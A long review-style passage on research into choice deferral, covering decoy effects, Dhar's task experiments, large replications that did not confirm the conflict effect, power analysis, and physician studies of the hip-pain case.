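In marketing research, a decoy is an inferior option that makes another look better. Dhar cited this research to support the prediction that adding an inferior product would increase purchases. That support is now less secure. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) accept that researchers have documented dozens of cases in which a decoy helps the option it resembles, but argue that the effect may occur only under restricted conditions.

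A decoy can help one product at the expense of another without changing how many people buy. *Choosing to Choose*, an article in *Management Science*, states that little research has examined whether decoys and earlier decisions lead people to choose at all. It proposes a model in which choices depend on a reference point and reports four experiments that supported the model's predictions.

Cancer screening is a direct test because people can refuse it. Stoffel, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the decoy effect to increase interest in colorectal cancer screening*, ran two online studies with people who had not intended to be screened. Adding an inferior hospital raised the share who chose screening at the better hospital rather than no screening from 39 to 54 per cent in one study and from 37 to 59 per cent in the other. Participants who saw the inferior hospital also found the decision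 less complex. The increase in the better hospital's share violates regularity, as in Dhar's study 2. The choices were again hypothetical.

A similar idea failed with counselling for smokers. In *Exploring the decoy effect to guide tobacco treatment choice*, participants who saw a decoy chose the target number of sessions about as often as those who did not. The decoy's only disadvantage was that it took longer, and some participants may have seen the extra counselling time as a benefit, in which case the decoy was not a dominated option for them.

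Real shoppers may not notice that one option dominates another. *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* analysed sales at an online diamond retailer and estimated that shoppers detected such pairs only 11 to 25 per cent of the time. When they did, sales of the better diamond rose. Some of those buyers might otherwise have bought a different diamond, so the increase does not by itself mean that fewer people left without buying. Dhar's students saw two short lists of features side by side on a page, so they were very unlikely to miss the comparison.

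## Experiments that keep the options and change the task

In the last four of the seven studies in the 1997 article, Dhar examined whether people defer more or less when they approach the same two options differently. Adding an option can hint at what else is on the market and change how good the first option looks. Showing two groups the same two products avoids both problems, so a difference in deferral must come from the task.

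A difference in deferral between tasks doesn't necessarily violate value maximisation, because a task can change what people know about their own tastes or what they stand to gain by waiting. The design can't test regularity, because no options are added to the set. But it can show whether deferral rises and falls with the difficulty of choosing, as Dhar would expect, and as Tversky and Shafir would too.

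### Rating features, taking both options and pricing features

In study 4, 190 students chose between two vacation spots, two blind dates, two apartments and two college courses. Each option had three good features and two bad ones. Half only read the descriptions, while the other half first rated how much each feature made them more or less likely to choose that option. Those who rated the features deferred 55 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who only read them. Dhar borrowed the rating task from Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, who had found that students gave college courses more similar ratings after evaluating every feature.

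Students who rated the features also gave the two options more similar scores for overall attractiveness. Once Dhar controlled for the gap between these scores, the task no longer had a significant effect on deferral, which fits the claim that closeness in value causes deferral. But students gave the scores along with their choices, and someone who has just picked a vacation spot may score it higher for that reason. Rating every feature also makes people dwell on faults they might otherwise have skipped, which could make both options less appealing. Dhar does not report whether the task lowered the average score.

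Study 5 tested whether students deferred because they could choose only one option. The 280 students considered cassette tapes, elective courses, applicants to a college and plans for a Friday night. They deferred 26.5 per cent of the time when offered one option, and 44.5 per cent when offered two but allowed to take only one. When allowed to take both, they deferred about 23 per cent of the time and took both about 42 per cent of the time. Dhar argues that students who disliked both options, or expected to find something better, would have had no reason to defer less when they could take both.

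Taking both is itself a new option, however, so value maximisers might also defer less. Dhar replies that this would happen only if the two options were worth more together than separately, but it could also happen if they were worth exactly the sum of their separate values. Suppose a student values a film at 3, a dinner at 3, both together at 6 and an evening working on a term paper at 5. The student will stay in if only one outing is possible and go out if both are. In Dhar's Friday night problem, which offered these activities, deferral fell from 16 to 2 per cent. Without that problem, deferral still fell by 24 points, but the same argument could apply to tapes or courses.

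Study 5 also contains Dhar's best evidence that adding an option increases deferral. The 18-point rise from one option to two has a 95 per cent interval of 11 to 25 points if each student's four answers are unrelated. If the four answers give no more information than one, the interval is 4 to 32 points, which still excludes zero, unlike the corresponding intervals in studies 1 and 2.

In study 6, another 190 students chose between closely matched pairs of answering machines, cordless phones, binoculars and computers. Half of them first put a dollar value on each difference, for example, how much more they would pay for one extra outgoing message. A student who would pay $8 for that message and $12 for 15 extra minutes of recording values the machine with the longer recording time $4 more. Pricing the differences lowered deferral by 15 points. In study 7, Dhar repeated the exercise with 160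 students and pairs in which one product was clearly better, and deferral fell by only 3 points, which was not significant.

The table gives the same two extreme intervals for each change of task. Dhar reports the fall in study 5 as 21 points, but the figures for the four problems average closer to 22.

| Change of task | Deferral without it | Deferral with it | Change, points | Interval if answers are unrelated | Interval if four answers are worth one |
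|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4, rating every feature | 38.0% | 55.0% | +17 | +10 to +24 | +3 to +31 |
| Study 5, permission to take both | 44.5% | 22.8% | −22 | −28 to −15 | −35 to −9 |
| Study 6, pricing features of close options | 44.5% | 29.5% | −15 | −22 to −8 | −29 to −1 |
| Study 7, pricing features when one option is better | 18.5% | 15.5% | −3 | −9 to +3 | −15 to +9 |

Dhar included study 7 to rule out the possibility that pricing simply helps people judge whether a product is worth buying. If it did, it should also have reduced deferral when one product was clearly better. But the evidence that pricing works differently in the two cases is weak. The falls in deferral differ by 12 points, with an interval from 3 to 21 if the answers are unrelated and from −6 to 30 if four answers carry only as much information as one unrelated answer. Deferral also had less room to fall in study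 7, where it started at 18.5 per cent, and the students came from a different university.

The four studies support the view that people defer more when they have trouble identifying the better option, but don't settle why people have that trouble. Dhar rejects the idea that difficult trade-offs cause deferral, yet the exercise that reduced deferral in study 6 was practice at making trade-offs. A value maximiser who was unsure of their own tastes might also defer less after the exercise, since pricing the features leaves less to learn by waiting.

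### Which question comes first

A shopper may decide whether to buy before deciding what to buy, or may treat "neither" as one more answer alongside the products. Dhar and Nowlis (2004), in *To buy or not to buy*, compared these two ways of asking the question. When people were first asked whether to buy, deferral depended more on whether the products' shared features were good or bad, and on information about the product category as a whole.

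The two flats from earlier share a view, but one is damp and the other is noisy. Someone comparing them can ignore the view, because it doesn't help to decide between them, and must then choose between damp and noise. Someone who first asks whether either flat is worth renting has a reason to count the view. This could explain why Dhar and Sherman found more deferral over pairs like this one. It also suggests that conflict between options should matter most when people start by comparing them.

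Later work by Itamar Simonson, one of Shafir's co-authors on reason-based choice, tested larger selections and varied the order of the questions. According to Stanford Magazine, students who picked a favourite flavour before deciding whether to buy were slightly less likely to buy from the larger selection. But overall, a larger selection made people more likely to buy, especially when they were deciding whether to buy that kind of item at all.

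Experimenters can also remove the no-choice option. If people who defer are undecided, forcing them to choose should push them towards options that are easy to defend, such as one that is average in every respect. Dhar and Simonson reported results consistent with this in 2003. When people could decline to choose, average options lost share relative to the others, and so did compromise options, which lie between two extremes. This suggests that some people who take a middling option in a forced choice would rather not have chosen.

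*Rejectable Choice Sets* offers another explanation, arguing that a no-choice option can change which product people choose even if nobody selects the no-choice option. People who can reject everything consider whether each option is acceptable as well as which is best. An option that is excellent in one respect but unacceptable in another could then lose buyers to a rival. A difference between free and forced choices therefore doesn't by itself show that conflict made anyone defer.

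### Painful trade-offs

Choosing a car can mean deciding how much safety to give up for a lower price. That is harder to think about than trading recording time for an extra message, because the buyer has to picture a crash. Luce (1998), in *Choosing to avoid*, proposed that people cope with the negative emotion these decisions cause by choosing an option that lets them avoid the trade-off, such as keeping the status quo.

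In two experiments, Luce found that people chose avoidant options more often when the decision was more emotionally charged. They also reported less intense emotion when an avoidant option was available. People took longer over the more charged decisions, and longer response times were associated with more avoidance. This counts against the idea that they avoided the choice to save effort, although someone could also think hard, fail to decide and then give up.

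Luce's results support a version of the conflict explanation in which the content of the trade-off matters as well as the gap in value. Choosing between two cars could require a painful sacrifice even if one is much better overall, and choosing between two similar answering machines could be hard without being distressing. But decisions that involve safety also have more serious consequences, which gives buyers good reason to take longer over them. Later researchers have retested Luce's finding with larger samples.

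Negative emotion doesn't always lead to deferral. *Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016) reports that fear unrelated to the decision made consumers less likely to defer. The effect therefore seems to depend on the source of the emotion. Keeping the old car removes the need to weigh safety against price, but it doesn't relieve a fear unrelated to cars.

### Important decisions

People may also defer a decision simply because it matters. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, tested this in seven experiments, each with 200 to 607 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant made only one imaginary decision, so the intervals don't depend on how similar a person's repeated answers are.

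| Experiment | Less and more important versions | Options | Deferred, less important | Deferred, more important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan affects 3% or 80% of retirement income | One plan | 69% | 87% |
| 2 | The same, with freedom to switch or quit | One plan | 65% | 79% |
| 3 | Laptop purchase reversible or final | Two laptops | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | Course has little or great effect on career | Three courses | 13% | 25% |
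| 5 | Two months' or two years' rental | One flat | 58% | 78% |
| 5 | Two months' or two years' rental | Two flats | 40% | 53% |
| 6 | Two months' or two years' rental | One flat | 57% | 78% |
| 6 | Two months' or two years' rental | Two flats | 51% | 60% |
| 7 | Two months' or two years' rental | Two flats, one clearly better | 40% | 46% |

Importance raised deferral significantly in the first six experiments. It did so even when only one retirement plan or one flat was on offer, so conflict between the offered options can't be the whole cause. If importance mainly made such conflict harder to resolve, it should have had a larger effect with two flats than with one. The effect was somewhat smaller with two, but the difference was not significant.

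Much of this deferral could be sensible. A flat that is $20 a month cheaper saves $40 over two months but $480 over two years, so it's worth looking for longer before signing the longer lease. Waiting is also more valuable when the buyer can't undo the purchase. Krijnen and colleagues treat the final laptop sale as a more important decision, but participants rated it only about 7 points higher for importance on a 100-point scale. A rational buyer would be more cautious about a final sale anyway.

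Experiment 4 was meant to remove these advantages of waiting. Participants knew that there were no other courses and no more information, and that all three courses started in twelve months whether they enrolled now or next month. Some would also lose a $20 discount by waiting. People still deferred more when the course mattered more for their career, and the discount made no significant difference.

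Even so, a month of thought could help someone who was unsure which course they preferred. If it raised the chance of picking the right one by 10 percentage points, and the right course was worth $1,000 more than the wrong one, waiting would be worth $100. If the difference was only $50, waiting would be worth $5, less than the discount. Krijnen and colleagues propose that people treat importance as a cue to take more time, and they don't consider this generally irrational. The experiment makes it unlikely that participants waited just to look for better offers, but it doesn't show that they gained nothing by waiting.

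In experiment 7, importance had no significant effect when one option was clearly better, and Krijnen and colleagues suggest that it stops mattering in such cases. The estimate is too imprecise to establish this. If the two groups were the same size, the interval around the 6-point rise runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 17. That range includes the rises with two flats in experiments 5 and 6.

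Experiments 5 and 6 also directly test the effect of adding a rival. The single flat cost $780 a month, which participants were told was a very good price. The second flat was slightly better located and cost $820 in experiment 5 and $840 in experiment 6, also a very good price. Adding it reduced deferral from 68 to 47 per cent in experiment 5 (a fall of 21 points, with an interval of 13 to 29) and from 67 to 55 per cent in experiment 6 (a fall of 12 points, with an interval of 4 to 20). Tversky and Shafir reported the opposite effect, in samples several times smaller.

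Value maximisation predicts this result if some participants preferred the better location to waiting. Conflict could still have increased deferral, but by less than the attraction of a second good flat reduced it. Krijnen and colleagues raised the second flat's rent to $840 to create more conflict, and deferral then fell by less. But the higher rent also made that flat a worse offer, and the difference between the two decreases could be due to chance.

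People seem to overlook how importance can lead to deferral. Krijnen and colleagues told 100 people about an employer who brings in an expert to explain why saving for retirement matters. Three-quarters expected more employees to enrol afterwards, and none expected fewer. The experiments suggest that emphasising importance could instead make employees put off enrolling, although the researchers did not test this with real pension decisions.

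### Deadlines and refusing both options

Time pressure can mean having less time to think or less time before an offer ends. Dhar and Nowlis (1999) limited thinking time and reported that this reduced deferral when the options were in conflict but not when the choice was easy. They argued that people in a hurry experience less conflict because they use simpler rules, such as picking the option that is better on the most important feature. This result supports a conflict explanation more directly than a drop in deferral before an offer ends would, because such a deadline can reduce deferral just by making people who wait risk losing the offer.

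In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral as two forms* (Berens and Funke, 2020), 312 participants, mostly German students, each considered eight versions of a decision about a seminar, an evening out, an internship or an apartment. The versions differed in how soon the decision was due, how attractive the options were and whether a piece of information was missing. Participants could take either option, decide later or refuse both, so their answers distinguished deferral from refusal.

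| Version | Decided later | Refused both |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive options, distant deadline | 19% | 1% |
| Attractive options, close deadline | 1% | 1% |
| Unattractive options, distant deadline | 25% | 52% |
| Unattractive options, close deadline | 3% | 49% |

The table covers versions with full information. Across all eight versions, participants put off 24 per cent of decisions when the deadline was distant and 2 per cent when it was close. They refused both options 36 per cent of the time when the options were unattractive and 1 per cent when they were attractive. Participants also put off decisions more often when they found them difficult, but difficulty had no clear relationship with refusal.

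Many earlier experiments combined postponing the choice and rejecting both options in one no-choice option. In Berens and Funke's study, people faced with two good options sometimes postponed the choice but almost never turned both down for good. The postponement could reflect a reluctance to commit, but it could equally be sensible, because someone with a month to enrol loses nothing by waiting. Students almost never deferred when the deadline was close, which suggests that any difficulty in choosing between the good options was rarely strong enough to make them give up both. Every version offered two options, so the study can't show whether people would have deferred less with only one.

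Participants saw all eight versions of the same situation, with the changing details underlined, which may have exaggerated the effects by drawing attention to the contrasts. Berens and Funke found no link between a decision's importance and deferral, which seems to conflict with the findings of Krijnen and colleagues. But Berens and Funke did not vary importance. Each participant rated it once, after all eight decisions, so the analysis largely compares people who differed in how important they thought the same situation was. Krijnen and colleagues randomly assigned importance, so their experiments are better evidence that it affects deferral.

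Participants were least satisfied when they deferred, averaging 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 70 when they chose an option and 73 when they refused both. Deferring may leave people dissatisfied because they still have to make the decision. Harder decisions may also have caused both the deferral and the dissatisfaction, in which case making people choose at once wouldn't necessarily have left them happier.

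## Large replications that did not confirm the effect

In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Ioannis Evangelidis, Jonathan Levav and Itamar Simonson retested the findings of Tversky and Shafir, Dhar, and Luce on much larger samples. They re-analyzed published data and conducted 40 replications with 26,703 participants. They conclude that the earlier findings may not replicate, and that further research is needed to establish a robust link between decision conflict and deferral. Simonson had helped to explain the effect in a 1993 paper on reason-based choice, written with Shafir and Tversky.

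Some of the 40 studies were direct replications, which repeat the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. Others were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different products or a different procedure. When a direct replication fails, the original result may have been a fluke, or people may have changed since. The effect may still exist after a failed conceptual replication, but depend on a detail that the new study changed.

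### The three comparisons

The replications cover three comparisons: one option against two that require a trade-off, a choice that requires a trade-off against a choice with a dominated option, and Luce's difficult trade-offs against easy ones. In each comparison, the earlier studies had found more deferral when there was more conflict, but the new data cast doubt on all three results.

Only the comparison of one option with two tests the effect of adding an option. In the new results, adding one may have reduced deferral. *New Insights into the Dynamics of Deferred Decisions* (Evangelidis, 2020), a seminar abstract, described an earlier version of the project with 35 replications and 21,686 participants. People who saw two options with a trade-off were "predominantly less—rather than more—likely to defer" than people who saw one of the two alone. Evangelidis argued that adding options rarely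 increases deferral.

The published abstract covers five more studies and about 5,000 more participants than the 2020 abstract, and it no longer states that deferral mostly fell. The 2020 abstract describes all 35 of its studies as replications of the effect of adding an option. If most of them went into the final article, the evidence on dominated options and on difficult trade-offs may come from far fewer studies.

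### What samples of this size can detect

The statistical power of an experiment is its chance of producing a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. The CD player experiment had just over 120 students in each group, which gives a standard error of 6.2 points. The standard error measures how much the results would vary by chance if the experiment were repeated. A difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points here, so an experiment of this size has only an even chance of detecting a true 12-point increase.

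For a power of 80 per cent, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 of these reach the threshold, and another 0.84 leave only one repetition in five below it. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of deferral. With 0.34 and 0.46, n is about 260.

The 40 replications had 668 participants on average. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, has about an 89 per cent chance of detecting a 12-point increase. If every replication had been that size and the true increase were 12 points in each, about 36 of the 40 should have detected it. A study of that size has only about a one in four chance of detecting a 5-point increase, so a single null result is weak evidence against a small effect.

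Pooling the studies gives a much more precise estimate. If half of the 21,686 participants in the 2020 version saw one option and half saw two, the margin of error on the overall difference would be about 1.3 points, compared with about 10 points for the 1992 pen and CD results combined. In an average weighted by precision, the two 1992 experiments would count for less than 2 per cent. They should count for more if the effect varies from product to product, because a precise average over other products would then predict the effect for pens poorly. And since the same team ran the replications, any flaw in how it chose products or worded the no-choice option could affect many of them. The team has made its data available, so other researchers can check.

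Small experiments that reach significance can greatly overstate an effect. If the true increase is 5 points, an experiment the size of the CD study reaches significance only when chance raises the observed increase to 12 points or more, over twice the true figure.

The p-curve is a method for detecting this kind of problem using only the significant results in published work, and *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* cites three papers on it. If there is no effect, p-values between .04 and .05 should be as common as p-values below .01. If the effect is real and the studies have 80 per cent power, about three-quarters of the significant p-values should be below .01 and only about 3 per cent between .04 and .05. The 1992 comparisons of one option with two give two-sided p-values of about .054 for the CD players and .012 for the pens. Well-powered studies usually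 produce lower values, but two results are too few to form a curve, and the method would exclude the CD result because it is just above .05.

### People who answer at random

If some participants click at random without reading, they will defer half the time when they can either take one product or defer, and a third of the time when a second product is available. Their answers therefore make adding a product appear to reduce deferral, and a larger sample doesn't correct this bias.

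Let c be the share of participants who answer at random and Δ the true change in deferral among the rest, in percentage points. The observed change is

(1 − c)Δ − 16.7c

where 16.7 is the gap between a half and a third, in points.

| Share answering at random | Observed change if the true change is zero | Observed change if the true change is +12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +12 |
| 8% | −1.3 | +9.7 |
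| 20% | −3.3 | +6.3 |
| 42% | −7.0 | 0 |

If a fifth of participants answer at random, measured deferral falls by about 3 percentage points even if adding the product has no effect, and a true 12-point increase shrinks by almost half. Detecting the smaller increase would take about 960 people per group instead of 260.

Random answers would have to come from about 42 per cent of participants to hide a 12-point increase, and from 23 per cent to hide a 5-point increase. Random answering is probably less common than that in carefully run studies. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) reports two experiments, each with 600 people recruited online. Shafir and Cheek excluded 8 per cent from one and 6 per cent from the other for failing an attention check or not confirming that they had answered non-randomly. Attention checks are an imperfect measure,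 since some careless people pass and some careful people fail.

The distortion disappears if people first say whether they want to buy anything, because someone clicking at random then defers half the time, however many products they see. It also disappears when both groups see two products, as in comparisons of a trade-off with a dominated option or of a difficult trade-off with an easy one. Random answers then only shrink the difference between the groups. If a fifth of participants answered at random, the 22-point gap in deferral between Tversky and Shafir's two pairs of CD players would still be about 18 points.

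Large studies can detect other influences on deferral. Gunadi and Evangelidis (2022) ran six preregistered experiments with 5,713 participants on how past prices affect decisions to postpone hypothetical and actual purchases. They proposed that people defer more after a price has risen than after it has fallen, especially if it changed in one large step. Krijnen and colleagues found that importance raised deferral among online participants. The failed replications are therefore hard to attribute to online participants being generally unable to respond to the details of a choice.

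### How appealing the first option is

Adding a good option, y, to an existing option, x, can make some people more likely to defer and others less likely. The net effect depends on how many people would have taken x anyway. Suppose that a fifth of those who would take x if it were the only option defer when y is added, and that three in ten of those who would reject x take y.

Suppose x is appealing and 20 in every 100 people defer when they see it alone. If adding y leads 16 people to start deferring and 6 to stop, deferral rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Now suppose x is less appealing and 60 in every 100 defer. If adding y leads 8 people to start deferring and 18 to stop, deferral falls from 60 to 50 per cent. People respond to conflict in the same way in both cases, but an experimenter would report Tversky and Shafir's effect in the first case and its reverse in the second.

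The experiments with known rates of deferral fit this idea surprisingly well.

| Experiment | Deferred with one option | Deferred with two | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, pens | 25% | 53% | +28 |
| Dhar, study 5 | 26.5% | 44.5% | +18 |
| Tversky and Shafir, CD players | 34% | 46% | +12 |
| Dhar, study 2 | 35.5% | 47% | +11.5 |
| Dhar, study 1 | 41% | 52% | +11 |
| Krijnen and colleagues, experiment 6 | 67% | 55% | −12 |
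| Krijnen and colleagues, experiment 5 | 68% | 47% | −21 |

Deferral rose most where few people turned down the single option and fell where most people did. Chance explains part of this pattern, because if too many people happen to defer in the single-option group, the first figure in the row is higher and the change is lower. But chance can't account for a spread from 25 to 68 per cent. A more serious problem is that all five increases come from students in the 1990s, and both decreases come from online participants about two decades later. The table can't separate the effect of the first option's appeal from the effect of differences between these groups.

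*Decide To Defer* (Su, 2023) gives more direct evidence that appeal matters. Participants deferred more when average value was low and when the options were similar to one another, and average value was the strongest predictor. This supports Dhar's claim about closeness but suggests that closeness matters less than how good the options are. Su also found large differences between people. Of the 45 participants classified, 28 deferred less than about a fifth of the time. A sample with many such people would show little deferral whatever the experimenter did.

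An experimenter could test this explanation by varying the price of both products in a single pair. If the explanation is right, adding the second product should increase deferral when the prices are low and reduce it when they are high. The explanation could also account for why some studies did not find more deferral with a trade-off pair than with a dominated pair. The second option is better in the trade-off pair, so it can attract people who don't want the first. The explanation is less useful for explaining Luce's comparison, which changes the difficulty of the trade-off but not the number of options.

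### Wanting something to compare

People may also turn down an option because it is the only one offered. *Single-Option Aversion* (Mochon, 2013) reported a series of lab studies in which consumers wanted to search more when they saw only one option. *Why are consumers less likely to buy a product when it's the only option?* (2013), a summary from the University of Chicago, gives the example of a shopper who would buy a Sony DVD player if it were next to another model but not if it were the only one.

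A fall in deferral does not by itself violate regularity, because a value maximiser may stop deferring when a second player is added, though only to buy that player. If the Sony itself sells better with a rival beside it, the increase in its share does violate regularity. Adding an unattractive pen also increased the Cross pen's share, but that pen was plainly worse than the Cross, and Mochon distinguishes single-option aversion from other known effects that raise an existing option's share. Tversky and Shafir and Mochon therefore both reported violations of regularity, although adding an option increased deferral in Tversky and Shafir's study and reduced it in Mochon's.

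Mochon's results suggest that the desire to search drives single-option aversion, rather than the information that additional options provide. That information can be useful, since a buyer may not know whether a camera's shutter speed is good until another camera provides a benchmark. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* cites the psychologist Christopher Hsee's work on how preferences change when people evaluate options together instead of separately. But people who first saw only one option were also more likely to keep searching when more options appeared later, which would be odd if they had only lacked a benchmark.

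Single-option aversion could explain why adding an option reduced deferral in many of the replications, since it makes people who see only one option defer more. It would not explain a failure to find more deferral over difficult trade-offs than over easy ones, because everyone in that comparison sees more than one option. It is also unclear why the aversion was so weak in 1992, when two-thirds of Tversky and Shafir's students bought the Sony on its own. Perhaps the one-day clearance price gave them a reason to stop looking.

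Mochon's single-option aversion depends on the desire to search, so its strength should depend on what people get if they don't choose. A student who could keep $1.50 or take a pen had no chance to look for other pens, so the aversion should have had little influence. Adding a second prize raised deferral by 28 points in that study, compared with 12 points for the CD players, where waiting meant learning about other models. The difference between those increases could easily be due to chance. A better test would be a large experiment that offered the same products with either a fixed sum of cash or a chance to search as the no-choice option.

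### Products that have aged

Part of Shafir's reply to critics of a different finding could also apply to deferral. In 1993 Shafir asked people to decide a custody case between an average parent and a second parent with more striking strengths and weaknesses. The second parent was chosen by 64 per cent of those asked whom to award custody to, and by 55 per cent of those asked whom to deny it to. The two figures would add up to 100 if choosing and rejecting were opposites, but they came to 119. Two later replication projects did not confirm the result.

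Shafir and Cheek argue that the descriptions had changed meaning. When they asked people to rate each feature from −5 to 5, "average working hours" scored about 2 and "reasonable rapport with the child" scored 2.4. They say both were neutral 30 years earlier, although the original ratings no longer exist. They wrote new versions with features that suited current opinion and obtained totals of 128 and 119 per cent, in samples of 552 and 564. Their sample sizes followed psychologist Uri Simonsohn's guideline that a replication should have at least 2.5 times as many participants as the original. Under that guideline, a replication of the two CD groups that saw one good player or two would need about 613 people, slightly fewer than the deferral replications had on average.

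The CD player problem has dated more than the custody problem. Few people now want a CD player at any price, so a replication that kept the original Sony would start with an unappealing option, and adding a second could easily reduce deferral. $1.50 also buys less than it did. But these objections apply mainly to direct replications. Conceptual replications can use products that people currently want, and Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson included both kinds. A defender of the original effect would need to follow Shafir and Cheek's approach to the custody problem by piloting new products, checking that people like each one and find it hard to choose between the two, and then showing the increase in deferral in a large sample.

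Even a success of that kind would narrow the original claim, because Tversky and Shafir attributed the effect to how people handle conflict in general. If the effect appears only with carefully matched products, it is a poor basis for predicting how a patient or an employee will respond to an added option that nobody has tested.

### Research since the replications

Some theorists still treat the older findings as secure. In a version of the power logit paper dated December 2026, Gerasimou calls it "a well-established fact" that people often avoid choosing when good options are hard to compare. The paper cites Tversky and Shafir, as well as Dhar, but not the replications. This claim is broader than the one about adding an option, and people may well defer hard choices more than easy ones. But the replications are also relevant to the broader claim, since they include Luce's comparison of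 difficult and easy trade-offs.

Evangelidis has since re-examined a related finding by Dhar and Simonson, that average and compromise options lose the most share when people can decline to choose. In his commentary, accepted by the *Journal of Consumer Research*, nine large preregistered replications supported only some of Dhar and Simonson's hypotheses. The no-choice option did not systematically draw share from particular options, so choosing an average or compromise option is poor evidence that the person would rather have deferred.

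## Studies of physicians and other professionals

Most of the experiments so far asked students or online participants about consumer goods. Physicians know more about their options and are accountable for the result. They might defer less because they have clearer preferences, or more because they need a reason they can defend to a patient. Three research teams tested this with versions of the same case, a patient with a painful hip, and got conflicting results.

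### The 1995 survey

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed written cases to two groups of physicians and one group of politicians. A random half of each group received a version with one extra option.

The first group was 287 family physicians in Ontario. They read about a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain and decided whether to start a new drug. Among those who had one drug to consider, 72 per cent prescribed it, but among those who had two similar drugs, only 53 per cent prescribed either. Deferral therefore rose from 28 to 47 per cent. If the two versions went to equal numbers of physicians, the 95 per cent interval for this 19-point rise runs from 8 to 30 points, which makes the result stronger evidence than either of the 1992 comparisons of one option with two.

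Altinger and colleagues point out that every option in this case included a referral for surgery, so a physician who prescribed nothing may have been willing to wait for the specialist's opinion before choosing a drug. That opinion is more useful when there are two drugs to choose between, just as reviews are more useful to a family comparing two encyclopedias. Some of the rise could therefore have been sensible.

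The second group were 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons in a trial of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck. They had to decide which patients should have priority when operating rooms were scarce, according to a 1995 Stanford University News Service press release, *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in their review *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, report that the extra option made carotid surgery 35 per cent less likely. Their figure for the family physicians, 26 per cent, is the relative fall from 72 to 53 per cent, so the 35 per cent is presumably a relative fall too.

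The surgeons' result may not concern deferral, since they were deciding which patient should go first. Redelmeier and Shafir conclude that extra options push people towards either "a distinctive option" or the status quo, and the surgeons probably illustrate the former. If two patients on a list resemble each other, it may be easier to justify picking a third who stands out. If adding one of the similar patients made the distinctive one more likely to go first, that would violate regularity without anyone deferring a decision.

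The third group consisted of 41 members of Ontario's provincial parliament, who considered whether to close a hospital. Those given a second hospital to consider were more likely to close neither. Only 32 per cent of the legislators replied, compared with 77 per cent of the family physicians and 84 per cent of the specialists. With about 20 legislators per version, a difference between the versions needed to be around 30 percentage points to reach significance.

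Redelmeier suggested in the press release that competing proposals might help explain why health care reform had failed in the US Congress the year before. But a legislature can reject every plan without any member finding the choice hard. If three factions each vote only for their own plan, no plan wins a majority, even if every member would prefer any of the plans to no reform. The journal article was more cautious, describing the psychological factors as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

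### A repeat in Indiana

In a doctoral dissertation, *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski repeated the hip case with 190 physicians and found that they were as likely to prescribe a drug when two were available as when only one was. Roswarski and Murray (2006) describe what appears to be the same survey in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, but count 192 respondents. They wrote to 314 primary and emergency care physicians affiliated with the Indiana University Medical Center. When one drug was available, 54.5 per cent prescribed it, and when two were available, 56 per cent prescribed one of them.

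The interval for the change in deferral in Indiana runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 13. It excludes the 19-point rise in Ontario but not the 12-point rise that Tversky and Shafir found with CD players. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the Ontario and Indiana results only about one time in 40, so the physicians or the materials probably differed in some way.

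Roswarski and Murray suggest that supervising medical students protects physicians from the bias. Among physicians who did not supervise students, deferral rose from 33 per cent with one drug to 63 per cent with two (p = .040). Among those who did, it fell from 49 to 37 per cent (p = .143). Physicians who explain treatment decisions to students every week might well have reasons ready for choosing one drug over another.

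The evidence for this is weak. Judging from the percentages, only about 48 physicians did not supervise, or 24 per version, and the interval for their 30-point rise runs from 3 to 57 points. The two groups' responses to the second drug differ by 42 points, which would give a p-value of about .01 if supervision were the only factor tested. But the survey also examined experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education, and allowing for five factors raises the p-value to about .05. Physicians who supervise may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Altinger and colleagues describe both the Ontario and Indiana samples as academic physicians. If so, many of the Ontario physicians probably taught students too, and teaching did not prevent the effect among them.

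The dissertation also suggests that results from students may not carry over to physicians. In a case about treating lung cancer, psychology students' choices depended on how Roswarski worded the outcomes, but physicians' choices did not.

### The 2025 trial

Altinger and colleagues ran the largest of the three tests of the hip case. In May 2024 they recruited primary care physicians across the United States through Qualtrics, an online survey company, and paid them about $22 each. Of the 451 participants, they excluded 25 from one group and 24 from the other for answering too fast or failing attention checks. That left 200 who saw one alternative to the current plan and 202 who saw two or more.

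Each physician read two cases. The first updated the Ontario hip case, with current drug names and a new profession for the patient. The status quo was to refer the patient to a surgeon. The alternative was to make the same referral and start a new non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a type of painkiller that includes ibuprofen. The patient had already tried one NSAID without much benefit. One group of physicians was offered one new NSAID, and the other was offered two.

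In the second case, a patient with chronic low-back pain asked for another three-day supply of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began the order, an alert suggested switching to an NSAID, but the physician could continue with the opioid. The alert listed one NSAID for the first group of physicians and two, three or four for the second. A computer picked the NSAIDs at random from a longer list of suitable ones.

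| Case | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered two or more | Change, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% | +10 | +1 to +20 |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% | +26 | +17 to +35 |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% | +18 | +9 to +28 |

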